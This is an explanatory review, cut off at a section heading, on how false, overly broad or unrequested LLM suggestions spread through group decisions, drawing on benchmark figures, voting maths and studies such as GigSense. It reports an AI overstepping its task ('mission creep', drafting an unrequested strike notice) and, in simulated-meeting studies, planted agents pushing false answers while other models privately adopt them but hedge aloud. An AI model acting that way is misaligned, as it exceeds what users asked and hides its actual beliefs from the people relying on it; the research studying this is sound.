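# Erroneous and Overly Broad AI Suggestions in Group Decision-Making: Harms and Safeguards

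## What counts as a bad suggestion, and where it enters a group's work

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. Groups use LLMs to summarize reports and complaints, propose answers to a shared problem and keep discussions moving. Some of what LLMs contribute is false, too general for the case at hand, or irrelevant. The harm a bad contribution causes depends a good deal on the stage at which it enters the group's work.

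### From complaints to a demand

The first half of that work is *sensemaking*, in which a group gathers, sorts and interprets information until it has a shared account of its problem. A standard description, by Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, divides sensemaking into steps that people repeat as they learn more. In *GigSense*, Imteyaz, Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2024) applied these steps to the complaints of gig workers, who take single jobs through an app. The resulting LLM tool warns users about possible errors in the solutions it generates.

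In an invented example of these steps, five couriers for the same food app have 1,000 complaints from colleagues and want to agree on one demand to put to the company. First they *search and filter*, deciding where to look and what counts as a complaint. Next they *read and extract*, picking out the passages that matter. Then they *schematize*, sorting the passages into categories and counting them. They use the categories to *build a case*, working out possible answers from several angles. Finally they *tell the story*, settling on one answer and stating it.

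Imteyaz and colleagues treat the last two steps as making and choosing solutions. We call this work *solution production*, which means proposing, combining, judging and choosing answers to the problem as the group understands it, since a group can only solve the problem it believes it has. In practice, people move back and forth between the two halves, and they may return to the complaints after a weak proposal.

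The five couriers don't have time to read everything themselves, so they give it all to a model. If they had read it, they would have counted 380 complaints about unpaid waiting at restaurants, 270 about low fees per delivery, 210 about suspended accounts and 140 about other things.

### Kinds of bad output

The simplest kind of bad suggestion is a false fact. The model gives the couriers false information that the company already pays for waiting time in a neighbouring city. In 2025, an AI assistant made this kind of error when it gave police in Birmingham information about a football match that had never taken place.

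An inference can be faulty even when every fact behind it is true. For example, two thirds of the complaints date from after March, and the model concludes that an app update in March made conditions worse. That does not follow, because the couriers only began asking colleagues for complaints in March.

A summary can go wrong by leaving items out or by grouping them misleadingly. Suppose the model files half of the 380 complaints about waiting under "pay" and the other half under "restaurants". The list now shows 460 complaints about pay, 210 about suspended accounts, 190 about restaurants and 140 about other things. All 1,000 complaints are counted, and no single label is plainly false, since unpaid waiting is a pay problem and does happen at restaurants. But the most common complaint no longer appears in the list. The model might also skip 40 complaints written in Polish, which would make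 the totals slightly smaller, and people would notice only if they checked.

*Erroneous output* is a statement that is untrue or does not follow from the material the model received. It includes false facts, faulty inferences and faulty summaries. *Overly broad output* is a looser category. If five couriers ask for a demand to put to their company, the model might propose "fairer treatment and better communication", which no courier would object to and the company could accept without changing anything. A suggestion can also claim more than the evidence supports, as when the complaints come from one city but the model describes couriers nationwide. Or it can ask for more than the group can do, such as a lawsuit the five couriers could never pay for. A national union might find the same lawsuit sensible. Breadth therefore depends on who is asking, which makes it harder to score in an experiment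 than a false date or a wrong sum.

Another kind of bad suggestion is *unexpected output*, a contribution that the group did not ask for or could not foresee. For example, the couriers ask the model only to sort the complaints, and it also drafts a strike notice. Or it posts an accurate recap just as two members are about to settle a disagreement, and they lose the chance to settle it. Neither contribution is false, and the strike notice might remind the couriers of an option they had forgotten. Current systems have this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted, with "mission creep" a common result. This is a commentator's judgement rather than a measured rate.

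### A wrong summary and a wrong proposal

Suppose the couriers trust the distorted list. Pay is at the top, so they discuss pay, compare alternatives, check the arithmetic, and agree to demand 50 cents more per delivery. Nothing goes wrong in the discussion, but the demand does least for the people with the most common complaint, because a courier who spends half a shift waiting completes fewer deliveries and so gains less from the increase. If one of the five had proposed paid waiting time instead, the others could have pointed to the list and replied that hardly anyone had complained about waiting.

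A bad proposal is easier to catch than a bad summary. If the five have a sound summary showing that waiting is the main complaint, and the model suggests a higher fee per delivery, they can see that the fee doesn't address the complaint. They can then drop the suggestion and keep the rest of their work. To check the summary itself, they would have to go back to the 1,000 complaints, which they used the model to avoid doing.

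Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, make a similar distinction for research teams that analyse interviews and other qualitative data. In sensemaking, they fear premature closure, where the model's confident categories settle the interpretation before the analysts have engaged with the raw material, and the analysts shift from working out a meaning together to judging a ready-made one. In ideation, they fear premature convergence, where an early, polished concept pulls the team into a narrow range of options. They also describe how one person's lapse can spread to the whole team. When a researcher accepts the model's theme without scrutiny, both the theme and its bias enter the team's shared knowledge. This is a position paper, so it offers more argument than measurement, and the experiments behind it concern usability testing with several kinds of AI system.

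A wrong summary is not always worse than a bad proposal. Couriers who wait in restaurants every day may well notice that waiting is missing from the list, but probably none of them knows what the company pays in the next city. A bad proposal is also closer to action, since once the group has adopted it and sent it off, there is no later step to catch the mistake.

### Who sees the model's output

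An error spreads through the group differently depending on the model's role. One courier may run the complaints through a model on her own phone and bring the result to the meeting. The model is then her *private assistant*, and the other four take its output for her own opinion because they can't see where it came from. If all five do this with the same model, they may arrive with the same mistake and think they reached the same conclusion independently.

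As a *shared adviser*, the model answers the whole group, on a common screen or in a group chat. Everyone sees a mistake at the same time and has the chance to object, though the couriers still need a reason to check the answer more closely.

An *AI facilitator* steers the discussion without recommending an answer, for example by summarising what members have said or prompting quiet ones. It can still mislead the group. If its summary of the couriers' meeting leaves out the one remark about waiting, it has changed what they will talk about next without offering an opinion on the demand.

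Wang and Kuang object to the first arrangement, in which analysts consult a model separately, because it leaves each analyst to manage the model's biases and omissions although the whole team bears the risk. They want the model to act as a mediator whose contributions everyone can inspect and contest, with links to the supporting evidence and a note of what the model excluded. This mediator combines parts of the shared adviser and facilitator roles. For instance, it would point out when two researchers had read the same passage differently. Wang and Kuang concede that a model that determines which disagreements a team discusses may already be interpreting the data, a difficulty that applies to any AI facilitator.

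### Accepting and rejecting advice

An error harms the group only if people act on it. *Overreliance* means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance, which they distinguish from trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour that can be observed case by case. Someone short of time may use a model's summary despite distrusting it. Good results do not prove that reliance is appropriate, because someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will score 90% while accepting all of its errors.

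A person who agrees with the AI may have held the same view beforehand, so experimenters can measure reliance by asking for an answer, showing the advice, and then asking again. Of the 22 studies, 20 used a procedure with more than one step. Seven simulated the AI, which lets the experimenter choose when the advice is wrong. An error that experimenters insert on purpose is a *planted error*, as opposed to one the model makes by itself. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so they provide less evidence about people who know their subject, such as the couriers.

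Raees and Papangelis describe the usual experiment as one in which a single person receives advice from a machine and makes a judgment. A group of five couriers is more complicated, because each of them might privately doubt the summary but keep quiet because nobody else seems worried. The group would then accept wrong advice that no member would have accepted alone.

Researchers also study groups with the *hidden profile task*, which has a known best answer that members can identify only by sharing facts each of them holds separately. In a courier version, all five couriers know the same three points in favour of a higher fee, and each also knows a different one of five points in favour of paid waiting time. Counting all points equally, each courier sees three against one and prefers the higher fee, but if everybody shares what they know, paid waiting time wins five to three. Groups often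 miss the better option because members tend to talk about what they all know already. A model could help by drawing out the missing points, or make matters worse by, for example, summing up after only two people have mentioned theirs.

### How often current models are wrong

Some of the clearest recent figures on bad suggestions concern false facts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which now has 3,000 factual questions with open answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the original set of 6,000 in *AA-Omniscience*, drawn from academic and industry sources across 42 topics in fields including law, health and business. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that it built the test because ordinary tests give credit for right answers but do not penalize wrong ones, which rewards models and the labs that train them for attempting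 every question.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported "hallucination rates" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A month later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is easy to misread these numbers. The rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

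hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out correct answers and measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58 questions in 100 correctly. It answers 11 per cent of the other 42 wrongly, or about 5 questions. On the remaining 37 or so, it declines to answer or answers only partially.

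The firm also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which lets readers calculate the missing figures for other models. In the table, "about" marks a number calculated from the net score or the formula.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
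| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest share of correct answers, after Claude Fable 5.2, so its 59% corresponds to between 12% and 20% of all questions.

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gives far more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. The couriers gain from Fable's wider knowledge if they check what it tells them. If they check nothing, they may be safer with Gemini, which often leaves them to look things up.

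Newer models do not always guess less. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra but 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

These questions are hard by design. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the set in October, it removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. The test also covers only recall of facts, whereas in the couriers' case the model is given the material and sorts it wrongly. A model could answer all 3,000 questions correctly and still split the 380 waiting complaints between two headings.

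## Models of error: why a shared mistake can cost a group more than an individual

A model's error rate on a test describes the model working alone. The effect of its errors on a group depends on how many members share them, which is easiest to see when the group decides by vote.

### The jury theorem

Suppose the five couriers must choose between two demands, paid waiting time and a higher fee per delivery, and one of them really would serve their colleagues better. Each courier has a 70% chance of picking the better one. In a secret ballot the majority is right whenever three, four or five couriers are right:

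P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

(The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four.) The group is right more often than any one member because the couriers who are right usually outvote the ones who are wrong. A majority of eleven such couriers would be right 92% of the time, and a majority of a hundred and one would hardly ever be wrong.

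The *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, shows that adding voters makes a majority more likely to be right under two conditions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives these conditions: each voter must do better than chance, and the voters must judge independently. If independent voters do worse than chance, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, five independent voters who are each right 40% of the time form a majority that is right only 32% of the time.

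Errors are independent if knowing that one group member is wrong doesn't help you predict whether another is. Colleagues rarely meet this condition fully, because they read the same news and hear the same rumours. A model they all consult is another shared source, and it may influence them more than a rumour does.

### Five couriers and one model

Now give the couriers a model that is right 80% of the time and tells all of them the same thing. Each courier copies its answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges alone, as before. The average courier improves:

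0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

For the group, the two cases need separate sums. When the model is right, a courier is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and the majority is right 98.6% of the time. When the model is wrong, a courier can be right only by judging alone and judging well, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The majority is then right only 13.8% of the time. Together:

0.8 × 0.986 + 0.2 × 0.138 ≈ 0.816

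Each courier has become more accurate, but the group's accuracy has fallen from 83.7% to 81.6%. If five people were each right 76% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority would be right 90.7% of the time. Better individual judgment therefore adds seven percentage points to the group's accuracy, but the shared mistakes reduce it by about nine.

Whether the model helps depends on its accuracy, *a*. A courier gains from using it if 0.6*a* + 0.28 is more than 0.7, which means *a* must be above 70%. The group gains if 0.986*a* + 0.138(1 − *a*) is more than 0.837, which means *a* must be above about 82.5%. If the model's accuracy is between those two thresholds, each courier has a good reason to use it, but the group would do better if nobody did. A model that is right 95% of the time exceeds both thresholds and raises the group's accuracy to about 94.3%.

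The result also depends on how much the couriers copy. With the model still at 80%:

| Chance of copying the model | Average courier right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 72% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 74% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 76% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 78% | 80.3% |
| 100% | 80% | 80.0% |

A little copying helps. A courier who copies the model 20% of the time still has a 56% chance of being right when the model is wrong, so the group can outvote it. That chance falls below half once people copy more than about 29% of the time. A larger group then offers no protection, because each extra member is also more likely to be wrong than right when the model is wrong. A very large assembly that copied 60% of the time would be right 80% of the time, as often as the model.

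The example keeps the sums short by assuming that there are two options and that the couriers are equally able, don't talk before voting, and form their own judgments independently of one another and of the model. It also assumes they copy the model as often when it is wrong as when it is right. This last assumption matters most. If the couriers copied right answers 60% of the time but wrong ones only 30% of the time, the majority would be right 88.5% of the time, well above the figure without the model. Changing other assumptions makes the results worse. Questions that mislead the model may also mislead the couriers, so their own judgment would fail when they need it most. And with ten possible demands instead of two, independent mistakes would be spread across nine wrong answers, while copied mistakes would all be the same.

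### Would five different models help?

In the example, all five couriers hear one answer. If each asks the same chatbot privately, the replies may vary, but matching replies are weak confirmation. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked models hard science and mathematics questions, repeating each one 50 times, and collected 265,000 answers. In one set of results on graduate-level science, the repeated answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

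Using models from different companies seems to reduce the risk of shared mistakes, but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two different models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A group that picks only the most accurate models therefore gets less variety than the brand names suggest.

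Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same pool of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. When each firm used an LLM drawn at random from a set, about one in five got none. Some of these rejections are warranted, because a badly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere, but the result shows that a second or tenth model may differ little from the first.

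Errors can overlap more on specialized subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

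Kohli turned this kind of overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. If *k* voters have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

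k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, which is good, but independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel as a whole scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%.

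When the five couriers copy one model 60% of the time, the correlation between their errors is 0.32, so by the same formula their votes count as about 2.2 independent votes. People are not fully independent without AI either. Kohli estimates that human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same three sets of items, which is still about twice the figure for the models.

More voters cannot remove an error that they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model (2026)* derives the limit for voters who are all subject to one common influence. However many there are, the majority's error rate cannot fall below

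Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ)

where α is the accuracy of each voter, ρ is the strength of the common influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α at 0.7 and ρ at 0.3, the floor is about 17%. An unlimited number of such voters would do no better than five independent ones, who are wrong 16% of the time.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they come from comparing models two at a time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice what the correlations between pairs would predict. There seem to be some problems that every model gets wrong, and averages over pairs don't show this. On graduate science questions, the rate of shared failure was 12.7% when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing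 from a list. Groups mostly ask open questions, so the higher figure is probably more relevant.

A group can still outperform its members when they share many errors. *SynthAVE (2026)* checked product data with 21 combinations of model and prompt. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government (2026)*, three methods of classifying speakers at council meetings relied on the same model, but a majority vote among them still beat each one because between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it. Voting helps when the voters are about equally good and make partly different errors, but it hurts when several worse voters outvote one that is clearly better.

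Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why switching to a different company's model buys so little. Two checkers let a false claim through together with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each one accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both accept 20%. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, the average improvement that they measured from mixing model families, reduces the jointly accepted claims from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the old correlation but lowering each error rate to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. In their tests on 15 open models, the real benefit of mixing was smaller than the formula suggests for equal pairs. With one way of reading the models' internal states, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims against 9.8% for pairs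 from the same family. With another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Going by the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

A group can also change how many votes it requires. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents (2026)* used votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose the threshold that does the least harm when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse. If the couriers would lose a lot by sending a bad demand and little by waiting a week, they might require four votes instead of three. But they would need to know how often the members err together, and few groups keep such records.

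These are all measurements of models' errors on test questions, with no people involved. For the couriers, they suggest that using five brands of chatbot is somewhat better than using one, and that using a more accurate chatbot is better still.

### When the first answer decides the rest

A secret ballot at least lets every opinion count. Suppose instead that the couriers speak in turn, and each backs whichever demand seems more likely to be right, given her own view and what she has heard. If the first two favour the higher fee, the third can reasonably go along with them even if she leans towards paid waiting time, because two opinions outweigh her own. The fourth courier learns nothing from her choice, because she would have agreed whatever she privately thought. He goes along too, and so does the fifth.

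Economists call this an *information cascade*. Three opinions never reach the group, although nobody has been lazy or timid. The couriers' loss of accuracy is modest. If a courier who faces a tie follows her own view, the group is right 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% in a secret ballot.

A model does more harm when its answer comes first. The couriers know that it is right 80% of the time and that each of them is right only 70% of the time, so the first courier defers to it even when she disagrees. The second has then heard only the model's answer and a repetition of it, and defers as well. All five repeat the model's answer, so the group is right 80% of the time. If the model is right 71% of the time, it is still sensible for each courier to defer, but the group's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 71%.

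The remedy in this example is for the five couriers to write down their votes before they see the model's answer, and to overrule it only when at least four of them disagree with it. With the 80% model, they will then be right 88.1% of the time, which is more often than either the couriers or the model alone. *Beyond AI advice (2026)* likewise argues for combining human and AI judgments made independently.

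Hiring shows how an early mistake can last through many decisions. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning (2020)* models firms that hire one after another and use the record of past hires to judge which applicants will do well. The firms are rational and unprejudiced, and the workers are equally able from the start, but a false belief about one group of workers can still arise and persist. Each firm wants the best hire it can make today and has no reason to take a chance on someone so that later firms can learn from the result. The model doesn't include AI, but a hiring committee that asked an LLM to summarize such a record would get the false belief before its discussion began.

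### The same evidence counted twice

A cascade hides opinions that people hold, but groups can also make the opposite mistake and see more opinions than there are. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study a person who doesn't realize that an AI's advice rests on evidence she has already used, which they call *correlation neglect*. MIT publicized the work on 30 November 2026 in Zewe's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

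In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, and an AI is equally accurate. Based on the doctor's flag alone, the chance that a patient is ill is 6.5%. If the AI also flags the patient and its errors are independent of the doctor's, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI has read the same X-ray and makes the same mistakes as the doctor, its agreement adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes that agreement for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83.1% and may start treatment.

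In the general model, the person and the AI each draw on a common stock of clues. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who allowed for it correctly could never lose by seeing the AI's advice. Someone who ignores it has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here λ is the overlap, and the three τs measure the strength of her initial belief, her own evidence and the AI's evidence. The second term is the penalty for overlap and is zero when λ is zero.

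Whether the advice helps depends mainly on the overlap λ. If λ is below a half, most of what the AI contributes is new and even a weak AI helps, but above a half, a weak AI increases the person's error. For example, a person whose own evidence is exactly as strong as her starting beliefs has an expected error of 0.500 alone. With an overlap of 67%, an AI with 0.4 times the strength of her evidence raises that error to 0.510, while one with 0.9 times the strength lowers it to 0.488. If the overlap is above 75%, the person and the AI together are never more accurate than the better of the two alone.

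The longer text of the announcement, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes a team that does worse as the AI becomes more capable, because a better AI adds more weight to what the person already thinks. In the February version of the paper, this holds only up to a point. With an overlap of 85%, the loss given by the formula grows until the AI's evidence is about half as strong as the person's, then shrinks. The announcement also reports that a little distrust of the AI can offset double counting, which makes sense because a person who discounts the advice unknowingly corrects for some of the overlap.

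This theory describes one decision-maker. Amin and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, but they cite earlier ones in which people treated overlapping sources as separate. Groups seem likely to have more trouble recognizing the overlap. Five couriers who have all read the model's summary might each say it matches their own impression, when that impression came from the summary, so the meeting could appear to have ten opinions when it might have only one.

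### Meetings with a model in every seat

The calculations so far treat copying as a fixed probability, but people in a real discussion argue. Planting an error in hundreds of human meetings is slow and expensive, so many researchers have run the meetings with LLMs in all the roles.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model make the final decision after reading the opinions of five others. They instructed some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most deciding models stayed fairly accurate when one or two did so, but their accuracy fell sharply when three did, a majority. One of them, Gemma3 12B, was right less than 10% of the time when all five argued for the error. Longer wrong arguments lowered accuracy more than short ones. The main tests used models such as GPT-4o and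 Qwen2.5, which are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how current products perform.

In Huang, Zou and colleagues' *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some runs one copy kept asserting a planted false answer. After each round, the experimenters privately asked every other copy for its answer. The share that ended up with the false answer rose from 0.6% without the planted claim to 44.8% with it, on average over six models and three sets of questions. When three copies asserted the false answer, the share was 60.5%.

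The discussion gave little sign of this. With three planted voices, the other models privately held the false answer in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it aloud in only 19.7%. Those that still held the true answer openly rejected the false one in just 61.9% of their turns, and otherwise hedged, changed the subject or went along. A model facing one persistent voice alone adopted the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for a model with eight allies, a difference that could be chance. Initial knowledge didn't reliably protect models either. Of two that each knew 85% of the answers at the start, one abandoned 25% of them and the other 80%. However, the planted voice was unusually stubborn, repeating its claim for 16 rounds, so it was a stronger influence than a chatbot that gives the couriers one wrong figure and apologizes when challenged.

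LLM groups also fail when nobody is trying to mislead them, because they lose facts that only one member holds. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested this with hidden profile tasks, in which a model made the final choice from short notes on the discussion. When the notes kept facts in the order they came up, they preserved 86% of the facts that everybody knew and 26% of those that one member held, and the deciding model was right 22% of the time. The model was right 88% of the time when the notes prioritized the facts that the fewest members had mentioned.

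Keeping the rare facts does not work as a general rule for note-takers, human or AI. Imel and colleagues built 480 further tasks in which the misleading facts were sometimes the rare ones, and across all of them, keeping the rare facts worked no better than keeping facts at random. Keeping the *relevant* facts also failed when everyone shared the misleading ones, because a misleading fact can still be relevant. For example, a supplier may have passed every safety inspection but take nine days to answer an urgent call. Both facts are true and relevant, and notes that keep only one can reverse the choice.

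The deciding model also gave more weight to a fact when the notes listed several members beside it. The experimenters had given those members the fact, so the number of names was not evidence of anything. In the tasks where the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. A facilitator that writes "four of you mentioned pay" invites the same double counting. In free discussion, the models did worse with the full transcript than with no notes at all, which suggests that the useful facts had hardly come up.

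### Why simulated groups are a poor guide to people

These experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen to five couriers, and there is direct evidence that the rates would differ. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) started with 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in which players decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each person with an LLM that started from that person's first answer, then had the LLMs discuss the puzzle.

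The simulated groups agreed far more often than the human groups. Among the 45 groups in which every human posted at least one message, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the model groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% in a mode that reasons at length before answering. The gap was larger over all 100 groups, partly because about a fifth of the people never wrote anything, whereas the models almost always did. One silent member who keeps a different answer is enough to prevent full agreement. Groups simulated with a second, smaller model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than the human groups.

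Agreement was a poor sign of a correct answer. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning models still agreed in 99% of groups, but in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer. Of the human groups, which worked on the original puzzle, 13% agreed on a wrong answer.

A simulation of this kind will therefore tend to exaggerate how completely one error takes over a group, because it leaves out the people who stay unconvinced or never say what they think. The 44.8% that Huang and colleagues measured is not an estimate of how many couriers a persistent chatbot would persuade. Experiments that give misleading clues to human teams are a better source for that. The bias may not always run in the same direction, because Shao tested one puzzle with one correct answer, while a group deciding what to demand from an employer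 has no single correct answer and much more to argue about.

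## Studies of tools for framing problems and generating solutions

Some researchers have built tools that add an LLM to a group's work and tested them with people. One tool does almost exactly what the five couriers wanted.

### GigSense

Imteyaz and colleagues designed GigSense for freelancers on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. It collects posts from online forums the workers choose and app-store reviews with one to three stars. GPT-4 sorts the complaints into categories, such as payment or customer support, and summarizes each one. A chart shows how many complaints fall into each category, and workers can click through to read the original posts and upvote them. They can then discuss the problem in a chat, draft a plan in a shared document and post the solution they agree on. GPT-4 also proposes solutions.

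To guard against errors in its AI proposals, GigSense places them below solutions written by workers and displays a disclaimer that AI-generated solutions may contain errors. Neither safeguard covers the categories or summaries.

To test the tool, Imteyaz and colleagues recruited 24 freelancers and randomly assigned 12 of them to use GigSense. The other 12 used a plain list of the same complaints, ranked by upvotes and modelled on We Are Dynamo, an earlier site for organizing online workers. Everyone summarized problems, picked those that most needed attention and proposed solutions. Three hired raters then scored how feasible each solution was.

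| Measure | GigSense | Plain list |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for the tasks | 264 seconds | 863 seconds |
| Median number of problems identified | 10 | 6 |
| Median number of solutions proposed | 10 | 6 |
| Median feasibility, out of 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Mean usability score, out of 100 | 86 | 20 |

The differences in time and in the number of problems and solutions are large and statistically significant, even with so few people. The paper also reports a statistically significant difference in feasibility, but it gives a p-value of 0.248, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Either the p-value is misreported or the inference is wrong, and until the error is corrected, the study is weak evidence that GigSense leads to more feasible solutions.

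It is also unclear which part of GigSense helped. Its users had categories, a chart, summaries and AI proposals, while the control group had a list that they found almost unusable. Several people in the control group complained that they couldn't sort the problems, so perhaps adding categories alone would have removed much of the difference between the groups. Raters scored the text participants submitted, some of which GPT-4 may have written. One participant liked having "something to suggest" about unfamiliar problems, but people are least able to judge suggestions about problems they don't know well.

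GigSense's speed helps people with little free time, but it also leaves them hardly any time to check its output. Users each produced about 19 problems and solutions in 264 seconds, or one every 14 seconds. One was pleased to be able to read a summary "in under a minute" without opening the complaints. The study counted the problems that participants identified but did not measure whether GPT-4's summaries matched the complaints, so a participant who copied ten problems from a distorted summary would have scored well.

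Imteyaz and colleagues warn that unexpected outputs from an LLM could hinder both sensemaking and solution production, and that having an LLM may give the impression that more can be solved than is feasible. Their experiment tested neither warning. They planted no errors and did not compare people who received good suggestions with people who received bad ones.

The safeguards are also untested. Every GigSense user had both, so the effect of each is unknown. One user mentioned the disclaimer in an interview and said that you still have to use your own brain and experience. Another said that the suggestions "all seem aligned with my thoughts", which could mean that the suggestions were good or that they had influenced the user's thinking. A disclaimer is also the same for every suggestion, right or wrong, whereas error highlighting at least shows users where to look.

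Finally, the participants worked alone. They proposed solutions to problems that other workers had raised, but did not debate the solutions or agree on one. The study therefore provides no evidence about how five couriers would handle a bad suggestion together.

### What GPT-4 actually suggested

The appendix to the GigSense paper prints some of GPT-4's output, including good examples of overly broad suggestions that nobody planted. One category of problems covers faults in the platforms' apps, such as crashes, failed logins, late notifications and text that disappears when a page refreshes. GPT-4 offered five solutions: share experiences with other workers, leave reviews, campaign for better conditions (perhaps by starting a union), read the platforms' policies, and find other sources of income. Apart from the reviews, these have little to do with a crashing app and would fit almost any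 complaint about gig work.

One paragraph of advice appears word for word under two categories, scams and platform policy. It asks platforms to make clients more open about jobs and payments so that workers can avoid fraud. That makes sense for scams, but it doesn't address the workers' complaint under platform policy, which was that the platform did not show them who had viewed their proposals.

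The categories also overlap. The summaries for payment, customer support and scams all mention clients who don't pay and difficulty withdrawing money. A worker looking at the chart could not tell how many people had complained about nonpayment, just as the couriers could not see how many had complained about waiting.

The instructions to GPT-4 may be partly responsible. They called for solutions to each category of problem but left out who would carry them out, what those people could afford and what they had already tried. GPT-4 is also an old model, but a newer one would still lack these details unless someone supplied them.

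Few researchers have studied this early stage of the work. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) covers 61 studies of LLMs that help people develop ideas. In 53 of them, the researchers or organizers had defined the problem in advance, and only three used an LLM to help define it. Most of this literature therefore starts after the stage at which a bad summary would do harm. The review also found far fewer tools for groups than for individuals.

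### Do LLMs help people see a problem differently?

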